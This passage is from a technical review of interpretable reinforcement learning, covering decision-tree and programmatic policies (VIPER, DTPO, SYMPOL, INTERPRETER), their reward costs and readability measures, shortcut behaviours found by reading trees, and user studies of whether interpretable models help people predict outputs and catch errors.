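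The weights have a theoretical justification based on the difference between the value of the network's action and the value of the tree's action at each state the tree passes through. Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected total of these differences equals the reward the tree loses relative to the network. VIPER simplifies this by always subtracting the value of the worst action instead of the tree's action. This makes no difference when there are two actions, because only one can be wrong. But if three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 2, the weight is 8 even if the tree's only likely mistake would reduce the value by 0.1.

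An example adapted from the same paper shows why counting disagreements is not enough. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A side door near the left end leads to a prize of 30, and there is a prize of 29.5 at the right end. The expert walks left and goes through the door. If the agent always walks left, its policy matches the expert's in every square except the one with the door, but it walks past the door and wins nothing. If it always walks right, its policy differs from the expert's almost everywhere, but it wins 29.5.

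On the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes for perfect play with VIPER and 7,967 nodes with DAgger. But Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, that trees of a given size played Pong about equally well on average with or without VIPER's weights. They suggest that the network's action values may have been inaccurate, or that their different type of tree and way of limiting its size may have removed the weights' advantage. When a network provides only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability as the action value. This measures how strongly the network prefers an action, which may differ from how much reward a mistake would lose.

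### When the tree takes over

Rudin and colleagues class VIPER's trees as post-hoc approximations of a network. That is correct if the network still controls the cart and people use the tree to understand it, because the tree is then a false explanation wherever the two disagree. If the tree controls the cart, it is the policy, and its reward matters rather than its fidelity to the network. In the corridor, for example, "always walk right" would be a good replacement for the expert even though it would explain the expert's behavior very poorly.

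However, VIPER still trains trees to imitate the network, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* warns that such trees perform poorly if no tree can approximate the network well. A different strategy might suit a small tree better, but imitating the network is unlikely to produce it. Vos and Verwer also found that VIPER failed on tasks where its network had learned a bad policy.

Imitation can introduce new faults too, but a tree makes them easier to find. Bastani and colleagues trained a 31-node tree to play a simplified Pong, and it never lost in their tests. Both the tree and the ball's movement follow simple linear rules, so a solver could check a range of starting positions at once. It found one, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The original network did not make this mistake, although it might have had others that nobody could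 rule out. The team fixed the tree by adding one question at the top, and the solver then proved that it would never lose from any position in that range.

Distilled trees are often larger than necessary. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, remove the nodes that the policy visits least often, then run the smaller tree to measure its reward. If the reward falls too far, they restore the nodes. This check is necessary because, in a task such as cart-pole, a rarely used branch may be the one that stops the pole from falling. One pruning step reduced a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without loss of performance.

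### Training the tree itself

A decision tree can learn directly from reward instead of imitating another policy. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) starts with a single leaf that treats all states alike, and splits a leaf with a new question only when the split is expected to raise the reward by enough. Each leaf stores an estimated value for every action, and estimates for several possible splits.

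Suppose the best action in a leaf has a value of 10, and the agent spends half its time there. A question could divide the leaf's states into two equal groups whose best actions are each worth 14. The expected gain is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the threshold is 3, the algorithm does not yet split the leaf. The threshold then falls by 0.01% per step and reaches 2 after about 4,000 steps. At that point the algorithm adds the question, unless it has found a better one. After each split, the threshold returns to its starting level, which allows time for the value estimates in the new leaves to improve.

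Earlier methods split leaves to represent the action values accurately, which produced larger trees. They might separate states worth 14 from states worth 6 even if the same action were best in both groups. Conservative Q-Improvement would not split this leaf, because the gain of 4 and the loss of 4 relative to the average of 10 cancel out. But like CART, it can never change a question after adding it.

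#### Soft trees

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) softened decision trees so that policy gradients could train them. Each node calculates a weighted sum of all the variables and sends the state partly down both branches, for example 70% to the right and 30% to the left. Small changes in the weights then produce small changes in the policy, so the tree can be trained like a neural network.

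A soft tree is hard to read, so builders convert it into an ordinary tree after training. They keep only the most important variable at each node and make every question yes-or-no. This can change the policy. Suppose a node calculates 0.6 × angle + 0.5 × tip velocity and sends positive totals mainly to the right. With a scaled angle of −1 and a scaled velocity of 2, the total is 0.4, so the state goes mainly right. The converted node tests only whether the angle is positive, so it sends the same state left.

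*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) found severe losses of this kind when an agent had to swing up and balance a pendulum. One response is to make the soft tree more like its final form during training. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) does this by adding a penalty that pushes each node to rely on a few variables.

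#### Hard trees from the start

Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, avoids the conversion by using an ordinary decision tree throughout training. Each question in the tree has a yes-or-no answer when the agent acts, but during updates the computer treats the answer as if it came from a smooth curve so that it can work out which way to adjust the tree. People can therefore read the same tree that the computer trained. Training is less stable than with a neural network because a single change near the top of the tree can alter the whole policy, so SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as the agent improves.

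Vos and Verwer's method, DTPO, builds a new tree in each round:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Let the tree act for about 10,000 steps.
3. Use a separate neural network to estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected.
4. Calculate new target probabilities for each state, slightly higher for the actions that turned out well.
5. Fit a new tree to these targets with an ordinary tree-building algorithm. Keep it if it improves on the old tree by the method's estimate.
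6. Repeat, 1,500 times in the main experiments. Every ten rounds, test a version in which each leaf always takes its most likely action, and return the best of these versions at the end.

Unlike Conservative Q-Improvement, DTPO can therefore replace a bad first question. But each new tree learns only from the latest batch, so if that batch is small, the new tree can handle states missing from it badly, even if the previous tree handled them well.

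Both SYMPOL and DTPO use a neural network during training to estimate how well the agent is doing. The finished policy is a decision tree that does not include this network. A reader can therefore follow every decision without understanding the network, but still cannot see why training produced that tree instead of another.

#### Optimal trees for small problems

None of these methods can prove that its tree is the best of its size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) presents a method that can, for small problems in which the probability and reward of every transition between states are known for each action. It finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. A small tree can do better when it does not imitate the network, partly because it needs good actions only in the states it reaches itself and can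 ignore others that the network would visit.

A builder can write out such a description for a board game or a small grid, but not for most medical treatments. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also needs a description of the problem, but it lets a neural network learn which questions to ask as well as which actions to take, so the result can be written as a tree.

### Policies as programs

Unlike an ordinary tree of yes-or-no questions, a program can do arithmetic and use past readings. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduced PIRL, in which people design a small programming language for the task and write a sketch that limits the form the program may take. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed the program to switch between standard engineering controllers, but did not specify the conditions for switching or any of the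 numbers.

The search resembles VIPER. The computer first trains a neural network to drive. It then tries programs similar to the current one, tunes their numbers, and chooses the one whose outputs are closest to the network's. The chosen program drives the car, and the computer adds some of the situations the car gets into, such as heading for a wall, to the data for the next round. The search stops when the reward no longer improves.

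One program for acceleration uses only two of the 29 sensors. In plain words, it works like this:

1. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, set the target engine speed to 0.44. Otherwise set it to 0.40.
2. Calculate the gap between the target and the current engine speed.
3. Acceleration = 3.97 × the gap + 0.01 × the sum of the last five gaps + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − current engine speed).

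If the engine speed has been steady at 0.40 and the car is in the centre, the gap is 0.04 and the acceleration is 0.159 + 0.002 + 0 = 0.161. If the car is off-centre, the gap and the acceleration are both 0. An engineer can see that the program aims for a higher engine speed when the car is in the centre, and can change either target directly. The program is this clear largely because the people who wrote the sketch had already decided that the program should consist of familiar controllers.

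#### Objects and relations

Relational policies describe the state as a set of facts about objects. In Blocks World, where the agent stacks blocks into a given arrangement, the facts might be on(block1, block2) and free(block1). A rule such as "if a free block is on another block, move it to the table" works for any number of blocks because it does not refer to specific blocks.

Rudin and colleagues point out that PIRL and relational methods need a separate system to extract objects and their relations from camera images. A readable policy could therefore still act on a wrong fact from an unreadable image network.

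INTERPRETER, a 2024 method from Kohler and colleagues, distils a neural network into a decision tree and converts the tree into Python code that people can edit. For Atari games, it uses the positions of objects, read from the game's memory instead of the screen. Each question in the tree can test one variable or compare two. A tree that could test only one position at a time would need many questions to approximate a comparison such as "Is the ball above the paddle?" Kohler and colleagues found that such comparisons were essential for matching the original networks on the Atari games.

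### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write the program without a special language or a sketch. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) applied this approach to Atari games, with a Python program as the policy that takes the current observation and returns an action. After the program plays, the language model revises the code using a record of the play and written feedback. The programs were competitive with deep reinforcement learning after much less training time and far fewer interactions with the game.

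*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to games with several players. The usual method trains a new neural network to find a good reply to the other players' current strategies. In this paper, a language model writes the reply as code instead, with competitive results.

Language models are better at choosing the structure of a program than its numbers. For cart-pole, a model might produce a sensible formula for the push, such as a × angle + b × tip velocity, but poor values for a and b. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) therefore adds a numerical search that tunes these values in each program. Other researchers vary how they search for programs. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) compares three ways of evolving a population of programs to land a simulated spacecraft.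 *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) improves one program at a time and studies when to give up and start again, since each attempt takes minutes.

Some of this success may depend on how much the language model knows about the task. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) studies coding agents that wrote reusable decision programs, and examines how much access to the simulator's source code helped. That code contains the exact rules of the simulated world, but no equivalent code exists for a real patient with diabetes.

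A policy written as code can still be hard to read. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) learns programs for scheduling jobs and limits their depth to four, because deeper programs can represent stronger policies but are harder to understand. It also uses ChatGPT to interpret one of the programs. This interpretation is a post-hoc explanation, although a reader can check it against the code. Comments and variable names written by a language model also need checking against the calculations, which alone determine what the agent does. For example, a variable called "safe_distance" may hold something else.

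## What do readable policies cost, and what do they leave unexplained?

A decision tree with four paths can balance a pole, but harder tasks may need trees that nobody can follow. To find out how much reward is lost by using a readable policy, researchers have to measure both readability and reward. In a 2025 study, Kohler and colleagues copied neural networks into about 40,000 simpler policies and developed a way to compare the readability of different types of policy.

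### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are slow and expensive, so the paper instead uses two measurements that a computer can make. The time a policy takes to choose one action stands in for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes for the effort of reading the whole policy. Lipton had suggested measuring these two kinds of effort separately.

Before measuring a policy, the researchers rewrote it as plain Python that performs one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same score whatever their size, because ordinary software can run a whole layer of a network at once. With it, the ranking of policy types depended on the measure. Trees ran faster than neural networks, but a small network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

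To validate the measures, they compared these rankings with older user studies, in which people understood trees more easily than equations. The rankings by running time agree with that finding, but those by size sometimes do not. They did not show any of the policies to people. Neither measure accounts for what the variables mean. A computer runs "ball height > 40" and "x17 > 40" equally fast, and the clearer name makes the file larger. The measures can therefore show that a policy is too long to follow, but not that anyone understands it. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves instead, acknowledge that a larger tree with clearer variables may be easier to read than a smaller one.

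### How much reward is lost?

The simpler policies in the 2025 study were linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and much smaller networks. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 state variables in this version, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. No type of policy was best for every task. A small network offered the best trade-off for landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree offered the best one for Pong. The lander's policy could be simplified up to a point without losing reward. On Pong, the most complicated of these policies failed while simpler ones succeeded.

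"Solved" means passing a fixed score, which can be far below what the original network achieves. For HalfCheetah, Kohler and colleagues set it at 3,000. Ringer and Tokic copied networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, and their HalfCheetah tree passed that mark with little more than half the network's reward:

| Task | Network | Tree before pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
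| Lunar lander, on-off engines | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar lander, adjustable engines | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d, a walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree's win with on-off engines is weak evidence in its favor, because the network it beat scored well below the 200 points that count as solved. A tree with 1,024 leaves is also too large to read. As the tree for the lander with adjustable engines was pruned, its reward fell to 164 at 126 leaves, then rose to 206 at 32 leaves. Scores varied so much between episodes that part of this recovery may be luck, but the result suggests that a fairly small tree can land the craft.

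Training a tree directly avoids the copying step. Vos and Verwer limited trees to 16 leaves and compared their own method, DTPO, with VIPER, which copies a network. These are six of their 17 tasks, and higher scores are better:

| Task | Copied tree (VIPER) | Directly trained tree (DTPO) | Better of two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367 | 494 | 493 |
| Cart-pole, with the pole hanging down at first | 444 | 414 | 599 |
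| Pendulum | −207 | −628 | −149 |
| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 0 | 49 | 53 |
| Slippery 12 × 12 grid | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 |

Neither VIPER nor DTPO is reliably better at training trees. VIPER scored 0 at navigation because the network it copied also scored 0, and DTPO often got stuck on the slippery grid. Vos and Verwer report that a tree beat both networks on four tasks, but the leads were no larger than the variation between runs.

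The number of leaves a tree needed for a near-best score ranged from 4 for ordinary cart-pole to between 64 and 128 for the version where the pole starts hanging down. Vos and Verwer could explain parts of a tree limited to 32 leaves for that version, but thought it might already be too large to interpret completely. On this task, then, keeping the tree readable lowers the reward.

Marton and colleagues' directly trained trees had about 50 nodes on average. They matched the network on cart-pole, where both scored 500, and beat it by 0.95 to 0.76 on a grid where the agent must pass through a gap in a lava stream. On the lunar lander, however, the tree scored −57 and the network 241. The shape of the model probably doesn't fully explain this difference, since Ringer and Tokic's 32-leaf tree has a similar number of nodes and did far better on a closely related task.

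### Which constraints work?

In 2021 Rudin and colleagues asked which constraints would lead to an accurate interpretable policy. Experiments since then suggest that the questions in a tree need to match the structure of the task. Marton and colleagues conclude that ordinary trees work better for tasks with grids and categories than for physical movement, where an action may depend on several measurements at once.

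Letting a question compare two variables helps with some of these tasks. In their 2024 work on INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues found that 64-node programs with such comparisons matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games. The programs also matched the network on HalfCheetah but failed to control the Walker2d and Hopper robots. Tennis was hard too, until the team trained one 32-node program for each side of the net and added a rule to switch between them. The pair outperformed a single 64-node program, but a person had to notice that the game could be divided this way.

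### When does a good readable policy exist?

Rudin and colleagues also wanted a simple test that would tell a builder, before any search, whether an accurate interpretable policy exists. For one family of problems, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, proved that it always does. They consider a robot that must reach a goal by the shortest route around box-shaped obstacles. On a flat floor, their tree works like this:

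1. Extend the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole floor, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the floor into rectangles.
2. Find the robot's rectangle by asking questions that each halve the remaining possibilities.
3. Compare the routes through the rectangle's corners, and head for the corner on the shortest one.

The proof shows that at least one shortest route always goes from corner to corner. With k obstacles in d dimensions, the longest path through the tree grows in proportion to log k + 2^d. For 100 obstacles on a flat floor, up to 201 lines run in each direction, so 16 questions are enough to find the rectangle.

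The whole tree can still be enormous, because those lines create about 40,000 rectangles and the tree may need a separate branch for each. A person could follow any one decision but not read the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues object that the proof treats a policy as interpretable just because it is a tree. The result also assumes a known map and reliable movement, apart from a fixed chance that the robot stays where it is. The term 2^d grows from 8 in three dimensions to 1,024 in ten.

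For other problems, the number of state variables is the best available clue to how complex a good policy will be. Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the complexity of good policies in their 16 tasks, and the number of state variables accounted for 81% of the model's total variable importance when complexity was measured by running time. The pattern comes from a small set of tasks, so it cannot serve as a test for a new one. In practice, a builder has to search for a good small tree, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists, because the search method may have been poor.

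### From pixels to objects

A short decision tree would still be useless to a reader if its rules tested single pixels, such as whether pixel 5,212 is brighter than 90. Nearly all the readable Atari policies therefore take a list of objects and their positions as input.

This list is also a partial answer to another question from 2021, whether the state can be simplified. A computer can shorten the list further by dropping values that never change, such as the horizontal position of a Pong paddle. For Seaquest, this reduced 172 variables to 54. Rudin and colleagues describe a medical system that chooses treatments only where clinicians had treated patients differently, instead of at every time step. This made the state space much smaller and planning faster.

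A simplified state can leave out something the agent needs. If the list of objects for Seaquest omits the oxygen gauge, no policy based on that list can learn to surface for air. An object detector may treat the walls in Ms. Pac-Man as background, although the agent needs to know where they are to get through the maze.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that pass each screen through two layers of named concepts. The first lists the objects with properties such as position and colour, and the second calculates relations such as distance and speed. A decision tree then uses these quantities to choose an action. On nine Atari games, the agents scored at least as well as ordinary deep networks, although on some games people had helped them by removing irrelevant concepts or adding rewards.

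The objects came from the game's memory, where their positions are almost perfectly accurate. A robot would have to detect objects with a camera and would make mistakes. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a poorer detector by hiding 5% of the objects and shifting the rest by a few pixels. Performance dropped noticeably in only one game, but the test used small neural networks to choose actions. Trees may be more sensitive to such errors because they have hard cut-offs.

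### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When Delfosse and colleagues read the tree of an agent that played well, they found that the agent mostly ignored the ball. It based its moves on the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's.

The rule works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide. Ordinary test games would not have revealed the problem, because the agent kept winning.

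The team then made the opponent invisible but left it playing. Both the object-based agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps for the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. These networks may have learned the same shortcut that was visible in the tree, but their failure alone does not prove it, because a screen without an opponent is also unlike anything in their training.

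Removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining produced an agent that could play both versions. Kohler and colleagues later found that one of the six tests in their own Pong program used the opponent's position. They edited the code to use the ball's position instead. Without retraining, the program played ordinary Pong as well as before and also coped with an opponent that stops moving after each shot.

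### Rules without reasons

The Pong tree shows which action the agent takes in each state, without showing what the agent stands to gain from it later. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues' agents stayed at the bottom punching monkeys. A reader can find the rule for punching in the tree, but to understand why training produced it, the reader has to know that punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue. When the team added a reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo, the agent completed the level.

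Reward decomposition addresses part of this problem by giving each kind of reward its own prediction. Walker2d, for example, rewards the robot for staying upright and moving forward, and penalises large movements. Suppose an agent predicts these future totals for two possible steps:

| | Staying upright | Moving forward | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long step | 60 | 70 | −10 | 120 |
| Short step | 90 | 45 | −5 | 130 |

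The agent takes the short step, and the table shows that it gives up some speed because it predicts that it will stay upright for longer. Rudin and colleagues list this method among post-hoc explanations. But if the agent actually chooses by the total, it uses the parts of that total in its decision. The parts are still only predictions, usually from a neural network, and they do not describe the events the agent predicts, such as a stumble three steps later. Rudin and colleagues asked for interpretable models that capture the longer-term consequences of actions, and that request remains largely unmet.

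### Checking a policy with a solver

A solver can prove in advance that a policy will never take certain bad actions. For the lunar lander, an engineer could use one to check whether the policy would push the craft downwards in any state close to the ground.

Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions of this kind for each task and timed the proofs. The time rose steeply with the size of the network, as an earlier theoretical result had predicted. They tested only small neural networks and left out trees, because trees need different verification software and the times would not be comparable. The experiment therefore supports keeping networks small, but it does not show that trees are quicker to verify.

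Each question also covers only a single action. Whether the lander crashes depends on how it moves after that action. To prove that their tree would never lose at simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues also had to give the solver the rules for how the ball moves.

### Policies that need a memory

Sometimes the current observation is not enough to choose an action. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Karel, a simulated robot that moves on a grid and can sense only the cells next to it. On a staircase, the robot's sensors can give the same readings on the way up and on the way down. Adding the robot's last action to its input distinguishes the two cases, and a tree could use that variable like any other.

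A policy can also keep track of a mode. To leave a tight parking space, one policy drives forward and left until the car in front is too close, then backward and right. It repeats this until it has cleared the car in front, then straightens up. The same distances can call for different actions in different modes, so a reader has to know the current mode as well as the rules. Some neural networks also have a memory, but it consists of unlabeled numbers.

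### Do programs cope better with new situations?

Several papers claim that policies written as programs generalise better than neural networks to situations not seen in training. Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined the experiments behind this claim, including those of Verma and colleagues, whose racing programs finished laps on new tracks where neural networks crashed. But the programs also drove more slowly, which makes sharp bends easier.

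To test this explanation, they changed the reward for training the networks. For a car pointing straight along the track, the reward is

speed × (β − distance from the centre line)

so driving faster pays only while the distance is less than β. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 made the networks more cautious. These are average lap times in minutes and seconds:

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
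|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 networks) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

The networks can evidently generalise, so the original comparison did not isolate the effect of writing the policy as a program. The program was still more dependable. All three of its runs finished the new tracks, whereas only 13 of 30 cautious networks learned to complete G-Track-1 and only 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. No one tested whether a faster program would crash.

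In the Karel experiments, the program could sense only neighbouring cells, while one of the networks it beat had to process the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the program's sensors and its own last action. After training on small grids, the network was tested on a 100 × 100 grid and scored a perfect 1.00 on four of five tasks. The program scored 1.00 on two of those four, and 0.21 and 0.45 on the other two. Both failed almost completely at the fifth task.

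On the parking task, the programs succeeded in 26% of attempts in training and 16% with tighter spaces, compared with 86% and 18% for the networks. The programs' success rate fell less, mainly because it was much lower to begin with. However, two of the 30 programs solved all 100 of the tighter test cases, which none of the 15 networks did.

Rajabpour and colleagues think programs have an advantage on tasks that require an organised memory, and they propose a maze with so few walls that the agent must remember where it has been. A network with a memory averaged 0.09 out of 1 on the mazes used for training. A language model wrote a standard search program that scored 1.00 on those mazes and on much larger ones. But this was a single run, and the program assumes the agent can jump between distant cells, which a real robot could not do.

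Readable inputs do not guarantee generalisation either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested deep and object-based agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games. Both kinds of agent performed worse on the variations, many of which were simpler than the original games.

A readable policy can at least reveal such a weakness before anyone tests for it. Marton and colleagues trained a tree to cross a grid with lava in a fixed place and the goal always in the top right corner. It succeeded every time, but its branches showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid the lava. As they expected, it got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. After they retrained it with both in random positions, the new tree had branches for recognising the goal and solved the changed grids.

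## Do people understand and correct interpretable models better?

Reading a policy's tree showed Marton and colleagues that their agent would get stuck if the goal moved. Rudin's case for interpretable models assumes that other readers, such as doctors and judges, can catch errors in a similar way. Experiments with human users measure four abilities that this might involve:

- Predicting the output: can people work out what the model will say about a case?
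- Following good advice: do they rely on the model when it is right?
- Spotting mistakes: do they notice when it is badly wrong?
- Deciding well: are their final decisions more accurate?

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A doctor could correctly work out the stroke list's 23.8% risk and still not notice that it is too high for a patient who has just started a drug that prevents clots.

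### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, mostly on pricing New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants had a model with two variables, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

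In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's output, saw the real output, and then estimated the price. Those who saw the two-variable formula guessed the output best, by about 0.9 standard deviations according to the published test statistics. Those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no weights.

People who saw the short formula did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments than people who had the hidden eight-variable model. Following it would have helped, because the model's predictions were more accurate than the participants' final estimates. The third experiment measured how far people moved towards the model after making their own estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway. There was no significant difference on this measure either.

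To test whether people spot mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model doesn't account for this odd combination, and it predicts a price $700,000 higher than for the same apartment with one bathroom. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

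One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's output when they estimated the price, and people who knew the formula had correctly guessed a high figure. In the third, they saw their earlier price estimate instead, and the disadvantage disappeared. But the disadvantage returned in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. A message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the disadvantage, which fits the researchers' view that the weights had distracted people from the apartment.

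People's final price estimates followed a similar pattern. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model were more accurate than people without one. But the model overpriced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and there people with a model were less accurate than people without one. Seeing the model's weights made their estimates even worse.

### Judging predictions about photographs

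*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of image classifiers on 950 people, with 50 in each study. The table compares four methods on bird photographs. GradCAM draws a post-hoc heatmap for an ordinary network. The other three are interpretable by design. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches, ProtoPNet compares patches with prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

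| Method | Right predictions people believed | Wrong predictions people believed | Picked the right prediction out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

For the two "believed" columns, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. For the last column, they chose among four predictions for an image that the model had classified correctly, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers hid the species' names so that people had to use the explanations.

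Different methods did best on the two tasks. People believed right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones with ProtoPNet, but only 5 points more often with GradCAM. With every method, they believed more than half of the wrong predictions. GradCAM did best when people compared four explanations side by side, perhaps because its heatmap for the right species looked more coherent than the others. But when the model was wrong, GradCAM users picked the right species only 26% of the time, close to guessing.

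Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the patch it matched. Their ratings had no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's similarity scores, and the correlation for ProtoTree was only 0.06. Hoffmann and colleagues had produced such mismatches by altering images, but these occurred with ordinary photographs.

The prototype networks may have been at a disadvantage. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE grouped the prototypes by species and hid the similarity scores, so participants did not follow the same steps as the model. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because pilot tests showed the originals were overwhelming. The full ProtoTree has 511 questions, and participants had to answer only the last two on a path. The results may therefore understate how well the complete explanations work, but the pilot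 tests suggest most people could not have used them.

People still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without them to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Interpretable models or explained black boxes?

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison for tabular data. The participants were 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. The models predicted whether a student would fail or whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear model, and one black box, a random forest with or without SHAP values.

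People were about equally good at predicting the output of interpretable and black-box models and at naming the most important variable, with no statistically significant difference. They found the interpretable models more confusing. In the education group, people who had the black box without SHAP predicted the output best.

This is weak evidence that the two kinds of model are equally understandable. Each person did each task only once per model, and a difference can exist without reaching statistical significance. All participants also received a ranking of the model's variables, which contained the answer to the question about importance. Some participants misunderstood that question and named the variable that mattered most for the particular student or house they were shown.

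In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists an income dataset with six planted problems, and charts from either an additive model or SHAP. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the problems. For one problem, the researchers changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four people noticed. One participant looking at the additive model's curve said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense.

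The same researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those given the additive model read its charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those given SHAP. Some participants received charts with rearranged labels, which made the least important variables look the most important. Among them, additive-model users had less confidence in the model than SHAP users did. But few people in any group voiced suspicion, and only 18% rated the model's readiness for use as low.

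Easier charts did not lead to better answers in a later experiment. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about similar data and models:

| What participants had | Correct answers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59% | 20 minutes |
| Additive model with charts | 44% | 4 minutes |
| Black box with SHAP charts | 42% | 5 minutes |
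| Interactive tool, additive model | 41% | 3 minutes |
| Interactive tool, black box with SHAP | 42% | 5 minutes |

The additive model and the explained black box did not differ significantly. The researchers attribute the lower scores to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. Participants without charts more often read documentation and wrote their own code.

The gap between 59% and 44% is less than one question out of five, and the researchers wrote some wrong options to look right on the charts. The experiment is good evidence that ready-made charts encourage people to rush, but it does not show how much people would learn from studying an additive model's curves for 20 minutes.

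### Why the number of leaves is not enough

Algorithms such as GOSDT penalise leaves because a computer can count them, in the hope that smaller models are easier to understand. The apartment experiments partly support this, since people predicted a two-variable formula far better than an eight-variable one. To find out which kinds of complexity matter, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people and analysed the results of the 367 who passed practice questions and stayed on task. Participants used short sets of rules to recommend food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on outside knowledge. These are the changes in the time people took to answer correctly:

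| Change to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more intermediate concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | About 2 seconds |
| One more line | About 1 second |
| Each condition appears one more time | No significant change |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use, such as "rain or wind". People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the concept was named and defined separately than when its conditions were written out in each rule. A penalty based only on the number of lines would miss most of this delay. The result might not apply to the concept bottlenecks used in medicine, because a radiologist already knows what "bone spur" means.

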